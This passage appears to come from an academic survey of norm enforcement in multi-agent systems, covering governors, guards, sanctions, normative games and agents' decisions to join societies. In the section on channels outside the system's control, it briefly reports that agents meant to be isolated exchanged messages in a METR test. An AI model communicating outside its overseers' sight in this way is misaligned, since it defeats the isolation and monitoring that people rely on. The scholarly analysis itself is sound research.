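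The agents exchange their messages in "scenes", which are meetings with a fixed protocol. *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) introduced software that mediates these exchanges and can run any institution a designer has specified for it. Each agent has its own "governor", a program that receives the agent's messages and keeps a copy of the institution's current state. The governor passes on only the messages that the rules allow at that point.

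The sale of lot 12 could run as follows:

1. The auctioneer, an agent that belongs to the institution, opens the scene at 800 euros. Only agents registered as buyers can enter.
2. The firm's agent bids 900. Its governor confirms that the bidding is open, that the agent is a buyer and that 900 exceeds the current price. It forwards the bid, and every governor records 900 as the new price.
3. A rival bids 850. Its governor compares this with 900 and discards the message. The auctioneer never receives it, and the price does not change.
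4. The rival bids 950 and the firm's agent bids 1,000. Their governors forward both bids.
5. The auctioneer closes the bidding. The rival now offers 1,050, but its governor discards the offer because the rules allow no bids after the close.
6. The firm's agent enters a second scene, in which the only message that its governor will forward is an order to pay 1,000 euros.

Nobody has to detect or punish the forbidden bids at steps 3 and 5, because they never take effect. The institution also needs no information about how the agents work internally, because a governor restricts only what an agent can send.

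Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018) report in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* that norms cannot be violated in ISLANDER, a tool for specifying electronic institutions. Prohibitions are easy to enforce this way because the software can discard any forbidden message. Obligations are harder because, as Bench-Capon notes, if an agent has five possible actions, making one of them obligatory means removing the other four. When a payment is due, the governor, which relays the agent's messages, can block every message except the payment, but the agent can still send nothing. To rule that out, the institution would have to make the payment itself, which it can do only if it holds the money.

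### Choosing the best permitted act

An electronic institution lets an agent attempt a forbidden act and then blocks it. In *Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation* (2018), Odelstad and Boman propose a design in which the agent never makes the attempt. The norms first determine which acts are permissible, and the agent then takes the one whose outcome it likes best:

chosen act = the act with the highest utility(outcome of the act), among the permitted acts only

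The idea comes from economics, where some researchers describe consumers as maximising utility within limits that norms set. Odelstad and Boman say that norms define an agent's *Spielraum*, its room for manoeuvre.

Robots that collect nuclear waste on a grid illustrate the model. Each robot is in the middle of a protected zone of nine squares. One norm says that if two robots' zones do not overlap, neither robot may make a move that causes an overlap of two or three squares. Suppose a second robot is three columns to the right of the first, in the same row. The square to the first robot's right contains 10 units of waste, the square above it 6 and the square to its left 2. A move to the right would make the zones overlap by three squares, so the norm rules it out. The first robot moves up, because 6 units is the most it can collect with a permitted move.

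The model also defines precisely how much freedom a norm leaves an agent. For any state of affairs, such as the seller having the money, an agent can bring it about, bring about its opposite, or do neither. Each course may be permitted or forbidden, which gives eight combinations. The logic excludes the one that forbids all three, because the agent would have no permissible course. Of the seven remaining positions, the freest permits all three courses and the strictest permit only one. The auction's winner must pay, so it is in one of the strictest positions, while an agent that never bid is in a freer one.

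López y López's model lets the winner whose customer had defaulted weigh payment against keeping its cash. Odelstad and Boman's model excludes non-payment from the acts the winner compares, so the winner would pay even if keeping the cash had an importance of 900. This guarantees compliance only if the agent's programmer has adopted the design, so an open society also needs something like a governor.

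### How much autonomy survives

In each of these designs, agents have no autonomy over norms. They can neither reject a norm nor break it and accept the consequences. An agent may still decide whether to enter an electronic institution. If it can trade elsewhere, that decision gives it some say over the norms that bind it, but it has no further say once it enters.

Norms that make actions unavailable limit an agent's choice of goals much less than its choice of actions. The designer of a traffic law does not need to know where the robots will want to go, and an auction's rules do not determine which lots an agent should want. Shoham and Tennenholtz designed their laws for agents that acquire new goals over time.

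The designs differ most in how much autonomy over means they leave agents. The first traffic law leaves none, because a robot has only one legal move from each square. Under the second law, a robot with several destinations can plan the order in which to visit them, using criteria unknown to the designer and the other robots. In the auction, an agent can choose when and how much to bid, as long as it follows the protocol.

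But counting the remaining options can be misleading. The deposit rule removes only the winner's option not to pay and leaves it dozens of ways to bid. For an agent that urgently needs its cash, though, the missing option may matter more than all the others together.

Regimentation takes away an agent's ability to decide about a particular norm when circumstances change, but agents still have good reasons to accept it. The second traffic law forbids a robot to move the wrong way along a lane, but guarantees that the robot will reach its destination whatever the others are trying to do. Regimentation also works without threats, so it avoids the problem that a severe enough sanction leaves an agent little real choice.

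### Emergencies

Bench-Capon considers it usually undesirable to make a prohibited action impossible, because there is sometimes an overriding reason to violate the norm. The tunnel law, for example, forbids a train to stand still in the tunnel. Suppose a tree has fallen across the track just beyond the exit. A driver who could break the rule would stop, but a control system that made stopping impossible would drive the train into the tree. Bench-Capon still sees a use for models that remove forbidden actions, because they let a designer test what a norm would achieve if everyone obeyed it.

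As with the lawnmower, an exception would help only if the designer had foreseen the case. It would also weaken the law's guarantee, because if one train may stop in the tunnel, the other can no longer rely on the tunnel being clear. The designer would then have to find a new law that is safe in both cases. In an open society, the designer often does not know what the agents will be like, and the agents often change over time. Shoham and Tennenholtz concede that either condition can make it infeasible to design laws in advance.

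### Blocking a violation before it becomes unavoidable

Even when the designer has foreseen every case, a system that blocks violations as it runs may act too late, because an agent about to break a norm may have no permissible step left. *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) studies this problem. Despite "enforcement" in the title, the paper is about regimentation.

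The central concept in Alechina and colleagues' work is a guard, a function that takes the history of the system so far and returns the states that may come next. A good guard prevents every violation, permits everything that complies with the norm and never leaves the system without a permissible next state. They define one guard as leaving agents more autonomy than another if it permits everything the other permits and something more.

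One of their examples amounts to a robot choosing between two corridors when it may never enter a certain room. The first corridor is one-way and leads to that room in three steps, while the second leads somewhere harmless. A guard that checks three steps ahead detects the room and keeps the robot out of the first corridor. A guard that checks only two steps ahead lets the robot enter that corridor. It detects the room after the robot's first step, but the robot cannot turn back and has no permissible step left.

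For norms of the form "this must never happen", a guard that looks far enough ahead can always block every violation and nothing else. It may have to look as far ahead as the length of the longest path through the system that never repeats a state. For many such norms, a program can instead list, before the system runs, all the states from which a violation is inevitable. The guard then only has to keep agents from entering those states.

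A guard cannot perfectly regiment an obligation that has no deadline. Suppose the auction's norm required the winner to pay eventually. A winner that has not paid could always comply later, so a guard that permits everything compatible with the norm would let it keep waiting, possibly forever. A guard that forced payment on the tenth day would rule out payment on the eleventh, which the norm allows. The auction's actual norm avoids this problem by setting a three-day deadline.

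These methods assume that the guard has a complete map of what the agents could do and where each step might lead. The map grows very quickly with the number of agents. Two trains with three positions each have nine joint states, but ten such trains have 59,049. In an open society, the map may also become outdated whenever a new kind of agent joins.

### Norms that change with circumstances

The laws described so far always forbid the same actions in the same state. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016) argue in *Normative Multiagent Systems* that this is too rigid, since a human society has different norms in peacetime and wartime. They add a "normative state" that serves as a memory and changes as events unfold. What the norms forbid then depends on both this state and the state of the world.

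Some aims require a norm that takes past actions into account, as a simple case shows. A producer makes one item at a time, and two consumers keep asking for it. When both requests are pending, a fixed norm can forbid the producer to serve the first consumer, forbid it to serve the second, or allow either choice. Under either ban, one consumer never gets an item while the other keeps asking. If the norm allows either choice, the producer is free to neglect one consumer forever. A norm that keeps track of whose turn it is can guarantee that both get served.

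This flexibility makes norms much harder to compute. Deciding whether any set of fixed norms would achieve a given aim is NP-complete. Huang and colleagues prove that for changing norms the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the time needed to solve it grows exponentially with the size of the system and of the aim. They still find the result encouraging, because it shows that the problem can be solved and limits how many normative states are needed.

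As with social laws, a long computation may be acceptable if it happens only once. In an open society, however, it might have to be repeated when agents with new abilities arrive, and the newcomers would also have to work out which norms are in force. Huang and colleagues also show that a computer can check efficiently whether a newcomer will eventually recognise the norms however it behaves. It is much harder to determine whether a newcomer could recognise them by choosing its actions cleverly.

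### Channels outside the system's control

A governor can block a message only if the message passes through it. If two bidders agree by telephone that one will stop at 900 euros, every bid they send is still legal, so their governors forward them all. The seller of lot 12 gets a lower price, although nobody has broken the protocol.

The designers of electronic institutions accept a related limit by restricting their claims to agents that are willing to follow a common, explicit set of conventions when they interact. But an agent that is willing to bid through the institution may also have other ways to communicate, and its owner certainly does. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that even agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages in a test.

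Noriega and colleagues make the same point about commerce in general. Buyers and sellers are autonomous, so nobody can prevent a seller from offering illegal goods or keeping the buyer's money without shipping the goods. An auction house can forbid secret agreements between bidders, but it cannot block them, so it has to detect them and respond.

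## Norms backed by punishments and rewards

To respond to violations it cannot block, a society must decide who looks for them, what the response should be and who carries it out. López y López and colleagues write all of this into the norms. In their model, a norm lists the consequences of obeying and disobeying it, and further norms require particular agents to bring about those consequences. An agent can therefore work out what should follow from each choice before making it.

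### The parts of a norm

The model divides a norm into seven parts. The table below defines them and fills them in for the auction's payment norm.

| Part | What it contains | The payment norm |
|---|---|---|
| Normative goals | the states of affairs that the addressees must bring about or avoid | the seller has the price by the end of the third day |
| Addressees | the agents that the norm binds | all registered bidders |
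| Beneficiaries | the agents that gain when an addressee fulfils the norm | the seller of the lot |
| Context | the circumstances in which the norm applies | the bidder has won a lot |
| Exceptions | the circumstances that excuse an addressee | the seller has withdrawn the lot |
| Rewards | what an addressee receives for complying | none |
| Punishments | what an addressee suffers for a violation | suspension from the next auction |

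Some of these parts may be empty, but the model imposes five constraints:

1. A norm has at least one normative goal, since otherwise it would require nothing.
2. It has at least one addressee.
3. Its context is not empty, so an agent can tell when the norm applies.
4. Its context and its exceptions have no element in common. If "the bidder has won a lot" appeared under both, winning would create the duty to pay and cancel it at the same time.
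5. Its rewards and its punishments have no element in common, since the same result cannot encourage both compliance and violation.

López y López classifies norms partly by which of these parts must be filled. She adds a fourth category, social commitments, to obligations, prohibitions and social codes. Two or more agents negotiate a social commitment, and it must contain a reward. In her example, Mike promises to buy the cinema tickets on Saturday, and Ron rewards him by paying for dinner. The commitment can lapse once Mike has kept it, whereas a bidder is subject to the payment norm for as long as it belongs to the auction.

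A norm usually has many addressees, so if 19 winners pay and one does not, it may be unclear whether the norm has been fulfilled. López y López avoids this problem by giving each addressee its own copy of the norm, which she calls a norm instance. An agent has fulfilled its instance when all its normative goals are satisfied, whatever the other agents have done.

The model has no separate place for a deadline. López y López sometimes puts the time in the context, as in a family rule that children must be at home "every day at 9:00 pm". In the table above, the deadline is part of the normative goal. Either way, a programmer must make sure the software does not treat the winner as a violator on the first day just because the money has not arrived. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) gives every obligation its own deadline. The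 obligation stays active until the agent achieves the goal, the deadline passes, or the reason for the obligation disappears, and the software records which of these happened.

### Norms that activate other norms

Punishments and rewards are goals too, but agents other than the norm's addressees have to achieve them. The auction house cannot expect a bidder to suspend itself, so it needs a second norm that requires another agent to suspend the bidder. This second norm should apply only after a violation.

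López y López calls two norms interlocking when the fulfilment or violation of one activates the other. For example, if a plane cannot take off, the airline must find its passengers somewhere to stay, and if employees do their work, the employer must pay them. The context of the second norm includes the fact that an agent has fulfilled or violated the first.

An enforcement norm is a special case. It must meet two conditions:

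- its context includes the violation of the first norm;
- its normative goals include every punishment listed in the first norm.

López y López calls the addressees of an enforcement norm defenders. In her example, students must pay for their university accommodation, and a further norm states what the hall managers must do when a student refuses. In the auction, the two norms would work together as follows:

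1. The firm's agent wins lot 12. The context of the payment norm is now true, so the agent's copy of the norm becomes active.
2. The third day ends and the seller does not have the money. The agent has violated its copy.
3. The violation makes the context of the enforcement norm true. The auction house is the addressee of that norm, so it now has a duty of its own, to bring it about that the winner is suspended from the next auction.
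4. The auction house strikes the winner off the list of bidders and so fulfils the enforcement norm.

The enforcement norm makes the punishment in the first norm a duty of the auction house, so the bidder and the auction house both know what a violation leads to. The duty also limits the auction house as defender, which may suspend the winner from one auction but may not exclude it for a year or keep its deposit.

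Reward norms mirror this arrangement. A reward norm becomes active when an agent fulfils the first norm, and its normative goals include every reward that the first norm lists. López y López uses the term "promoters" for the agents that must provide the reward. Suppose the auction house offers every winner that pays on time 10 euros off its next fee. The discount becomes a reward in the payment norm, and a reward norm obliges the house to grant it.

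Ron's promise to pay for dinner is also a reward norm. López y López gives it an exception for when Ron has no money. If Mike expects Ron to be broke by Saturday evening, the promised dinner gives him little reason to follow the first norm and buy the tickets. An agent therefore has to check the exceptions in both norms to judge what it would gain by complying.

López y López's formula for interlocking is looser than her explanation of it. Under the formula, violating the payment norm activates a second norm if the payment does not follow logically from the second norm's context. The formula would therefore also link the payment norm to a rule about being quiet in libraries, because the payment does not follow from "the agent is in a library". A programmer who implements the model should explicitly include non-payment in the enforcement norm's context.

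### Who may punish

In this model, agents are allowed to punish only if an enforcement norm makes them defenders. López y López and colleagues give three reasons for this restriction. If many agents took on the task, they might punish an offender several times for one violation. Selfish agents might demand undeserved punishments, and selfish offenders might refuse to accept punishment from an agent without authority.

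All three problems could arise in the auction. If the seller, the auction house and a trade association each excluded the winner from a sale, the winner would miss three sales when the intended punishment was to miss one. A rival bidder could falsely accuse the winner to get rid of a competitor. And if another bidder announced that the winner was suspended, the winner could reasonably ignore it.

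A drawback of this restriction is that a norm without an enforcement norm, which López y López and colleagues allow, has no defender. If the auction's rules named a punishment for secret agreements between bidders but made nobody responsible for imposing it, no member of the society could legitimately do so. Designers therefore have to check that somebody is responsible for imposing each punishment.

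Agents other than a central authority can be entitled to enforce norms. Yan and colleagues distinguish three approaches to enforcement. A single authority may enforce the norms, some of the agents may act as police, or each agent may enforce the norms on itself. López y López's roles fit several of these approaches because one agent can hold more than one role. In a social commitment, for example, the beneficiary usually monitors the promise and may also be its defender. This suits an open society, because the seller of lot 12 knows better than anyone whether it has been paid. But a seller that also decided on the punishment would be judging its own case, so the auction house might prefer to let sellers report violations and keep the power to suspend for itself.

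### Who punishes an idle defender?

A defender is also an autonomous agent, so it may fail to punish. The auction house might overlook the missed payment because the winner is one of its best customers. To put pressure on the house, the society needs another enforcement norm with another defender. That defender might also do nothing, so each defender seems to need a further one, without end.

López y López and colleagues acknowledge this regress, which they trace to Ross, and answer that whoever creates the norms decides where it stops. Designers can reapply the model as many times as a system needs, and its definitions neither require nor forbid another level.

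Yan and colleagues give an example with two levels, written in a programming language for norms. An agent called alice has three seconds to achieve a goal. If she fails and is not in an emergency, the penalty is a fine, which a second norm gives an agent called bob two seconds to impose. If bob fails, the penalty is removal from the system, which Yan and colleagues assume the environment can carry out. The chain ends there because the designers have regimented the last punishment, in the sense of the previous section, so it does not depend on another agent's decision.

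Another way to end the chain is for the auction house to build its own defender so that it always suspends non-payers. The house can do this because it controls that program and the bidders' owners do not. It could also rely on the sellers. If they can leave for another auction whenever the house fails to act, the house has a reason to act even if no one has a duty to punish it.

These solutions show that López y López and colleagues' answer is sound but incomplete. A designer may stop the chain of enforcement norms at any point, but the last defender then needs another reason to do its duty, such as being built to obey or having an interest in the result. Without such a reason, adding levels only moves the problem to an agent further from the original violation.

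### Norms for changing norms

A society also needs a way to correct its norms, because its designers cannot foresee every conflict. López y López and colleagues handle this with legislation norms, which permit agents called legislators to issue new norms and abolish old ones. They restrict this power, like the power to punish, because members would otherwise use it in their own interests.

Suppose the auction house extends its deadline from three days to five to allow for a slow bank. In the thesis, the legislator abolishes the three-day norm and issues a five-day norm. The society then informs its members, who update their own copies. An agent still reasons with the old deadline until it learns of the change. That does little harm when the deadline becomes longer, but if the house shortened it to two days, an uninformed bidder could violate the norm while trying to comply.

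The enforcement norm has to change at the same time. If it still referred to the third day, the house would have a duty to suspend a winner that had two days left to pay. López y López does not discuss how legislators should decide on a change, and she does not limit what new norms may contain. A legislator could therefore issue a norm that extended its own powers, unless the designers added a norm against doing so.

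### When a sanction changes a choice

The structure of norms determines which punishment should follow a violation, but whether the punishment deters an agent depends on how much the agent would gain from the violation. Suppose an agent wins lot 12 for 1,000 euros and then finds the same equipment elsewhere for 960. It would gain 40 euros by backing out of the purchase, but if the auction house suspends it, it will miss a bargain worth 100 euros at the next auction. Winners pay sellers directly, so the house does not learn of every missed payment.

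Let g be the gain from the violation, s the loss that the sanction causes and p the probability that the agent suffers it. An agent that violates the norm can expect to gain g − p × s. An agent that counts only these three quantities therefore complies when

p × s > g

With g = 40 and s = 100, p must exceed 0.4 to deter the winner. If the house suspended only three in ten non-payers, the winner would back out, because it would gain 40 euros and expect to lose only 30.

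If defenders sometimes neglect their duty, the probability of punishment is lower than the probability of detection. Suppose the house learns of 45 per cent of missed payments, which would be enough to deter bidders if it always acted. If it acts in only 80 per cent of these cases, p is 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36, and a bidder can expect to gain by not paying. Whether bidders comply can therefore depend on how defenders behave, even when the bidders' own norms stay the same.

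The agent bases its decision on its own estimate of p. A newcomer that believes the house never checks will violate the norm, however often the house actually checks. This makes it useful that defenders, in López y López's account, can also warn agents about the consequences of a violation.

López y López and colleagues assume for simplicity that every violation is punished, although according to the thesis defenders have limited perception and may miss some. Yan and colleagues report that Fagundes and co-authors designed self-interested agents that compare the expected value of complying with that of violating, taking into account both the loss from a sanction and the chance of detection.

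A reward changes the same calculation from the other side. If every winner that pays on time receives a reward worth r, an agent complies when

p × s + r > g

With the 10-euro discount, p only has to exceed 0.3. The house can therefore make up for poor detection by rewarding compliance. But it has to give the discount to every winner that pays on time, including those that would have done so anyway. If 95 of 100 winners pay on time, the discount costs 950 euros, while the threat of suspension leads to at most five suspensions.

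### Mistakes and the cost of checking

Defenders also punish agents that have done nothing wrong. A winner may pay on the third day, for instance, but the bank's confirmation arrives on the fourth, after the house has suspended it. If f is the probability that a compliant agent suffers the sanction, compliance costs it f × s on average. Without a reward, it complies when

(p − f) × s > g

If the house wrongly suspends one in ten winners that have paid, p must exceed 0.5 instead of 0.4. If the house is equally likely to suspend winners whether or not they have paid, the sanction gives them no reason to pay, however severe it is.

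A society can try to compensate for poor detection with harsher sanctions. With p = 0.3 and f = 0.1, a loss of more than 200 euros would deter the winner. But a winner that always paid would then lose more than 20 euros per purchase on average through the house's mistakes. The harsher sanction would drive out honest bidders that usually save less than that by buying at auction, so the house might gain more from checking with the bank before it suspends anyone.

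Checking costs money too. Suppose each check costs the house 2 euros and always reveals whether the winner has paid. If a suspension costs the winner 100 euros, the house has to check at least 41 of every 100 sales, chosen at random, which costs at least 82 euros. If the sanction cost the winner 400 euros, 11 checks would be enough and would cost 22 euros. A society that wants to save on monitoring therefore has a reason to make its sanctions severe, and severe sanctions leave agents less choice.

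The defender's incentives can also undermine enforcement. Suppose the house hires an independent agent to do the checking and pays it 50 euros for each violation it finds. If each check costs the agent 2 euros, checking is profitable only when more than 4 per cent of winners fail to pay. Once the checks have brought violations below that level, a self-interested defender stops checking, and bidders that notice will stop paying. The house can avoid this problem by obliging the defender to check and paying it for each check, but somebody then has to verify that the checks took place.

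### Sanctions that hinder none of the agent's goals

In the calculation above, s is the loss to a particular agent. The auction house can write the same suspension into every bidder's norm, but it cannot make the loss equal for all of them. In López y López's framework, the loss depends on which of the agent's goals the suspension hinders. One goal hinders another if it conflicts with a step towards achieving the other. Suspension hinders the goal of buying chairs at the next auction because the agent has to be admitted before it can buy anything.

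If the firm is furnishing its only office and needs nothing after lot 12, suspension would not hinder any of its goals. For this firm s is zero, so p × s is zero even if the house detects every violation. If the firm obeys only under pressure, it has no reason to pay.

Between these extremes, a hindered goal is not necessarily out of reach, as López y López notes, and the agent may have another way to achieve it. If another auction sells similar chairs for 15 euros more, suspension costs the winner 15 euros instead of 100. Even if detection is certain, that is less than the 40 euros the winner gains by backing out.

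A suspended firm might also register a new agent under another name. The thesis rules this out by assuming that every agent has exactly one name and every name belongs to one agent. An open society can't assume this and has to establish it, for example by checking who owns each agent. Otherwise, the only penalty a suspended firm faces is having to register again.

One remedy is a sanction that affects a goal nearly all agents share. Most firms want to keep their money, so the auction house could fine non-payers if it had a way to collect the fine. Another remedy is to choose the sanction case by case. Yan and colleagues object to languages that attach a fixed sanction to a norm, because the right response depends on both the violation and the circumstances. In their language, a norm refers to separate "sanction rules", each with its own condition. One rule could fine a first-time offender,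 and another could suspend an agent after its third missed payment.

Yan and colleagues apply this idea to the control software of a laboratory plant that fills bottles with products such as yoghurt and milk. One agent manages each filling station, and another, the valve agent, estimates how fast the liquid flows through the valve. If the bottles contain too much or too little and the valve agent's record falls below a set standard, the station's agent corrects the flow estimate. After three violations in a row, the station's agent makes the valve clean itself. After five, the agent in charge of the plant stops sending orders to that station or calls for a manual repair. Yan and colleagues implemented the example in software but left testing it in the real plant and evaluating the agents' performance to future work.

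These sanctions can be useful without deterring the valve agent. Cleaning removes a cause of the violations, and sending orders elsewhere prevents the faulty station from spoiling more bottles. Suspension from an auction can also prevent further harm. It does not deter a bidder that never meant to return, but it protects the next seller if that bidder later tries to. A punishment may therefore be useful to the society even if it does not influence the agent's decision.

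### Compliance as a game

The gain from a violation, fixed in the discussion so far, often depends on what other agents do. *Normative System Games* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2007) treats compliance as a game in which every agent decides whether to obey a set of norms, knowing that the others face the same decision. Before the system starts, each agent chooses either to accept all the restrictions on its behaviour or to ignore them all.

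In their main example, two agents want the same resource, and whichever has it can keep it or hand it over. Each agent has goals numbered from 0 (least preferred) to 8 (most preferred), and its utility is the number of the highest goal that the system guarantees. Without a norm, both agents have a utility of 4, because it is always possible, but not guaranteed, that each will get the resource at some point. The norm forbids an agent to keep the resource on its turn. If both comply, each is sure to get the resource again and again, which raises its utility to 6. If only one complies, the violator's utility rises to 7, because it is sure to receive the resource and may keep it as long as it likes, while the other agent's utility stays at 4.

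The table shows how much each agent gains compared with having no norm. Agent 1's gain comes first.

| | Agent 2 complies | Agent 2 violates |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 complies | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent 1 violates | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both agents are better off if both comply than if neither does. Ågotnes and colleagues call such a norm individually rational. But if agent 2 complies, agent 1 can raise its gain from 2 to 3 by violating the norm, and the same is true for agent 2 if agent 1 complies. Full compliance is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. The other three outcomes are equilibria. For example, if agent 2 violates the norm, agent 1 gains nothing whether or not it complies, so it has no reason to change.

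The result explains why a norm that benefits everyone may still need a sanction. The model has no sanctions, but adding one is easy if the numbers in the table are amounts on a common scale. Suppose a violator can expect to lose 1.5. An agent that violates while the other complies then gets 1.5 instead of 3, less than the 2 it would get by complying. If both violate, each also loses 1.5, and either would do better by complying. Compliance is now the best choice whatever the other agent does.

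In the original model, however, the numbers only rank outcomes. A gain of 3 is better than a gain of 2, but not by any definite amount, so it makes no sense to multiply them by a probability or subtract a fine from them. Ågotnes and colleagues mention that their results would also hold with utilities on a common scale. The calculation with p and s needs at least a measure of how much each agent gains and loses. This is easy to find when all the consequences are in euros, but harder when an agent has to compare a fine with the loss of a customer's trust.

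They also show which agents a new norm could harm. Some goals concern what will happen on every possible course of events, such as never being permanently without the resource. If everyone complies, a new norm only removes possible courses of events, so it cannot undermine a goal of this kind that the system already guarantees. Other goals require that something remain possible, such as being able to keep the resource forever. A new norm may remove that possibility, so agents with such goals may lose out even when all the others obey.

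Ideally, a designer would find norms that agents have no incentive to break, so that sanctions are unnecessary. Ågotnes and colleagues prove that a designer with a complete description of the system and the agents' goals can quickly check whether full compliance with a given set of norms is an equilibrium. Finding such a set, or establishing that none exists, is NP-complete even with two agents, as is finding a useful social law.

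*Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games* (2023) examines how a principal outside the game can impose taxes that change agents' payoffs, so that the system behaves in a desired way. The weaker aim is for at least one equilibrium to have the desired property, and the stronger aim is for every equilibrium to have it. If only the weaker aim is met, agents may still settle on an equilibrium the principal did not intend. Taxes that change as the game proceeds can achieve the stronger aim in some games where fixed taxes cannot. But even with fixed taxes, deciding whether the weaker aim is achievable may take time that grows as an exponential of an exponential.

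Rewards can work in the same way. In the resource game, a promise of 1.5 to any agent that complies would also make compliance the best choice in every case. The reward would cost 3 per game, because both agents would collect it, whereas the threat of a sanction costs only the monitoring as long as both agents obey. *K-Implementation* (2011) shows that in a finite game with complete information, where the agents know everything that determines the payoffs, a large enough payment can bring about any behaviour the payer wants. With incomplete information, there may be no such payment. Open societies usually have incomplete information, since their members do not know one another's goals.

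## Joining a society and accepting its norms

An auction house can suspend only an agent that has registered with it. An agent decides to join the auction before it faces a payment deadline, and it may later have to decide whether to stay and whether to accept norms the house has issued since. According to López y López, earlier work treated entry as the society's decision, with someone selecting members for their abilities. She and her co-authors model the agent's own decision. The two decisions are separate because an agent that has chosen to join still has to be admitted.

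### What membership gives and costs

An agent that is thinking of joining a society compares what the norms would require of it with what they would do for it. In the model of López y López and colleagues, it proceeds in four steps:

1. It collects all the society's norms that would bind it. Their normative goals are its "responsibilities".
2. It collects the norms that would make it a beneficiary. Their normative goals, together with the rewards for fulfilling its own responsibilities, are the society's "contributions".
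3. It works out which of its goals the contributions would benefit and which the responsibilities would hinder.
4. It compares the importance of the two groups of goals.

The agent joins if the result meets the social satisfaction condition:

importance(goals that the contributions benefit) ≥ importance(goals that the responsibilities hinder)

Membership may therefore hinder some of an agent's goals, provided that it benefits other goals that are at least as important. López y López and colleagues write that the benefited goals must be more important, but their formula also allows them to be equally important.

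Suppose a firm is about to open a new office, and its agent has three goals that the auction's norms would affect:

| Goal | Importance | Relevant norm | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| furnishing the new office | 7 | sellers must hand over a lot once the buyer has paid | benefits the goal |
| keeping cash in the bank | 5 | winners must pay within three days | hinders the goal |
| keeping the firm's purchases secret | 3 | winners must let the house publish the price | hinders the goal |

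If a group of goals is as important as its most important member, the agent compares 7 with 5 and joins. A month later the lease on the office falls through, and the importance of furnishing it drops from 7 to 2. The agent now compares 2 with 5, so the condition no longer holds and the agent leaves unless something else keeps it there.

López y López and colleagues do not specify how to calculate the importance of a group of goals, and the choice of method can change the result. If the agent had added the numbers, it would have compared 7 with 8 and not joined. If it takes the maximum, it would stay satisfied even if the house introduced ten more norms, each hindering a different goal of importance 6, because no single goal would outweigh the 7.

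The condition also depends only on whether a norm affects a goal, not on how much. Suppose the house gives prompt payers the 10-euro discount. The discount slightly benefits the goal of keeping cash, so that goal appears on both sides of the comparison. After the lease falls through, the agent compares 5 with 5 and stays, although the discount is trivial beside the price of a lot. A programmer who implemented the condition would need to measure the size of each effect as well as the importance of the goal.

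Another weakness is that the agent counts every contribution as if the other members were sure to obey. Elsewhere in her thesis, López y López observes that the beneficiary of a norm can rely on it only if an enforcement norm backs it, and otherwise depends on the addressee's willingness to comply. The social satisfaction condition doesn't include this distinction, so it would lead the agent to join an auction whose rules oblige sellers to deliver but don't punish those that fail to. A more cautious agent would give less weight to contributions that nobody enforces.

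An agent that joins a society adopts all the norms that bind it, as a sign that it is willing to comply with them. It may still violate a norm later, because its motivations may have changed by the time the norm applies.

### Staying because of ties

People often remain in a society that no longer serves their goals. They may know of no other, or they may have promises to keep or friends who need them. López y López and colleagues include four such ties in their model, any of which can give an agent a reason to stay when the social satisfaction condition fails:

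- The agent has decided to comply with a norm and has not yet done so.
- Another member has helped the agent without being rewarded or threatened with punishment, and the agent feels obliged to return the favour.
- The agent belongs to a group whose members help one another unconditionally, and one of them needs its help.
- Another member threatens a goal that matters more to the agent than the goals its responsibilities hinder.

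In the auction, the agent might have won an item the day before the lease fell through. If it had decided to pay, it would stay until the seller had the money and then leave.

López y López and colleagues illustrate the first tie with a credit bureau, where an agent that has borrowed money cannot leave until it repays the loan. But under their formula, the tie exists only if the agent has decided to repay, so a borrower that has decided to default has no such reason to stay. The bureau would need some other hold on that borrower, such as a deposit or a claim against its owner.

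The formula for returning favours has the opposite fault. It requires that another member once fulfilled a norm that benefited the agent, but not that the agent still owes that member anything. An agent that had received one favour would therefore always have a reason to stay, even after repaying it. The formulas also do not weigh the first three ties against the goals that membership hinders, since the model compares importance only for threats. A friend's minor request would count as a reason to stay in a society whose norms hindered the agent's most important goal.

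### Conditions for adopting a new norm

Norms can change after an agent has joined, because norms of legislation entitle some members to issue new ones. The agent must then decide whether to adopt each addition. López y López and colleagues set four conditions:

- The agent is an addressee of the norm.
- It has not already adopted the norm.
- A recognised authority issued the norm.
- The agent has a reason to stay in the society.

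The first two conditions require only checking records. For example, if the auction house tells sellers to photograph their lots, an agent that only buys has nothing to adopt. The fourth condition makes adoption the agent's own decision, because the agent accepts the norm for the sake of goals or ties it already has.

The thesis states the third condition more broadly. There the issuer needs only some power over the agent, which may come from what the two can do for or to each other as well as from an official role. López y López wanted to include norms that arise from agreements and customs, which no authority issues. In her account, whenever an agent takes on a goal for someone else, it should make the commitment formal by adopting a norm. An "issuer" can thus be a rival or a friend with a request, and she gives eight reasons for accepting what it asks:

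| Reason | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | the issuer could hinder a goal more important than those the norm would hinder | a rival will outbid the agent on every lot unless it stays away on Friday |
| Exchange | the issuer offers help with a goal more important than those the norm would hinder | another firm will lend its van if the agent does not bid for lot 14 |
| Support | the issuer belongs to the agent's group of unconditional helpers | an agent from the same parent company asks for a clear run at lot 15 |
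| Reciprocation | the issuer once fulfilled a norm that helped the agent, without reward | a seller that once warned the agent about broken chairs asks it to collect a lot early |
| Legal authority | the society's norms entitle the issuer to make norms | the house requires buyers to collect their lots within a week |
| Punishment | the agent has violated a norm, and the issuer is its defender | the house tells a non-payer to stay away from the next auction |
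| Reward | the issuer has fulfilled a norm, and the agent is responsible for rewarding it | a carrier that delivered on time claims the bonus that the agent owes it |
| Benefit | the issuer is a beneficiary of an enforced norm that binds the agent | the seller of lot 12 demands its money by the third day |

An agent facing a threat or an exchange compares the importance of the goals affected. Suppose a rival threatens to make bids that would hinder a goal of importance 6 unless the agent stays away from Friday's sale. If staying away would hinder a goal of importance 4, the agent gives in. If that goal had an importance of 8, the agent would ignore the threat.

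With support and reciprocation, the programmer can choose how generous the agent is. It may help unconditionally, only if none of its own goals suffers, or only if the goals that suffer are no more important than a set limit. With a limit of 4, the agent would give up lot 15 if getting the lot had an importance of 3, but not if it had an importance of 5. López y López adds that a group may expel a member that refuses to help, which suggests that even this help is not always free of pressure.

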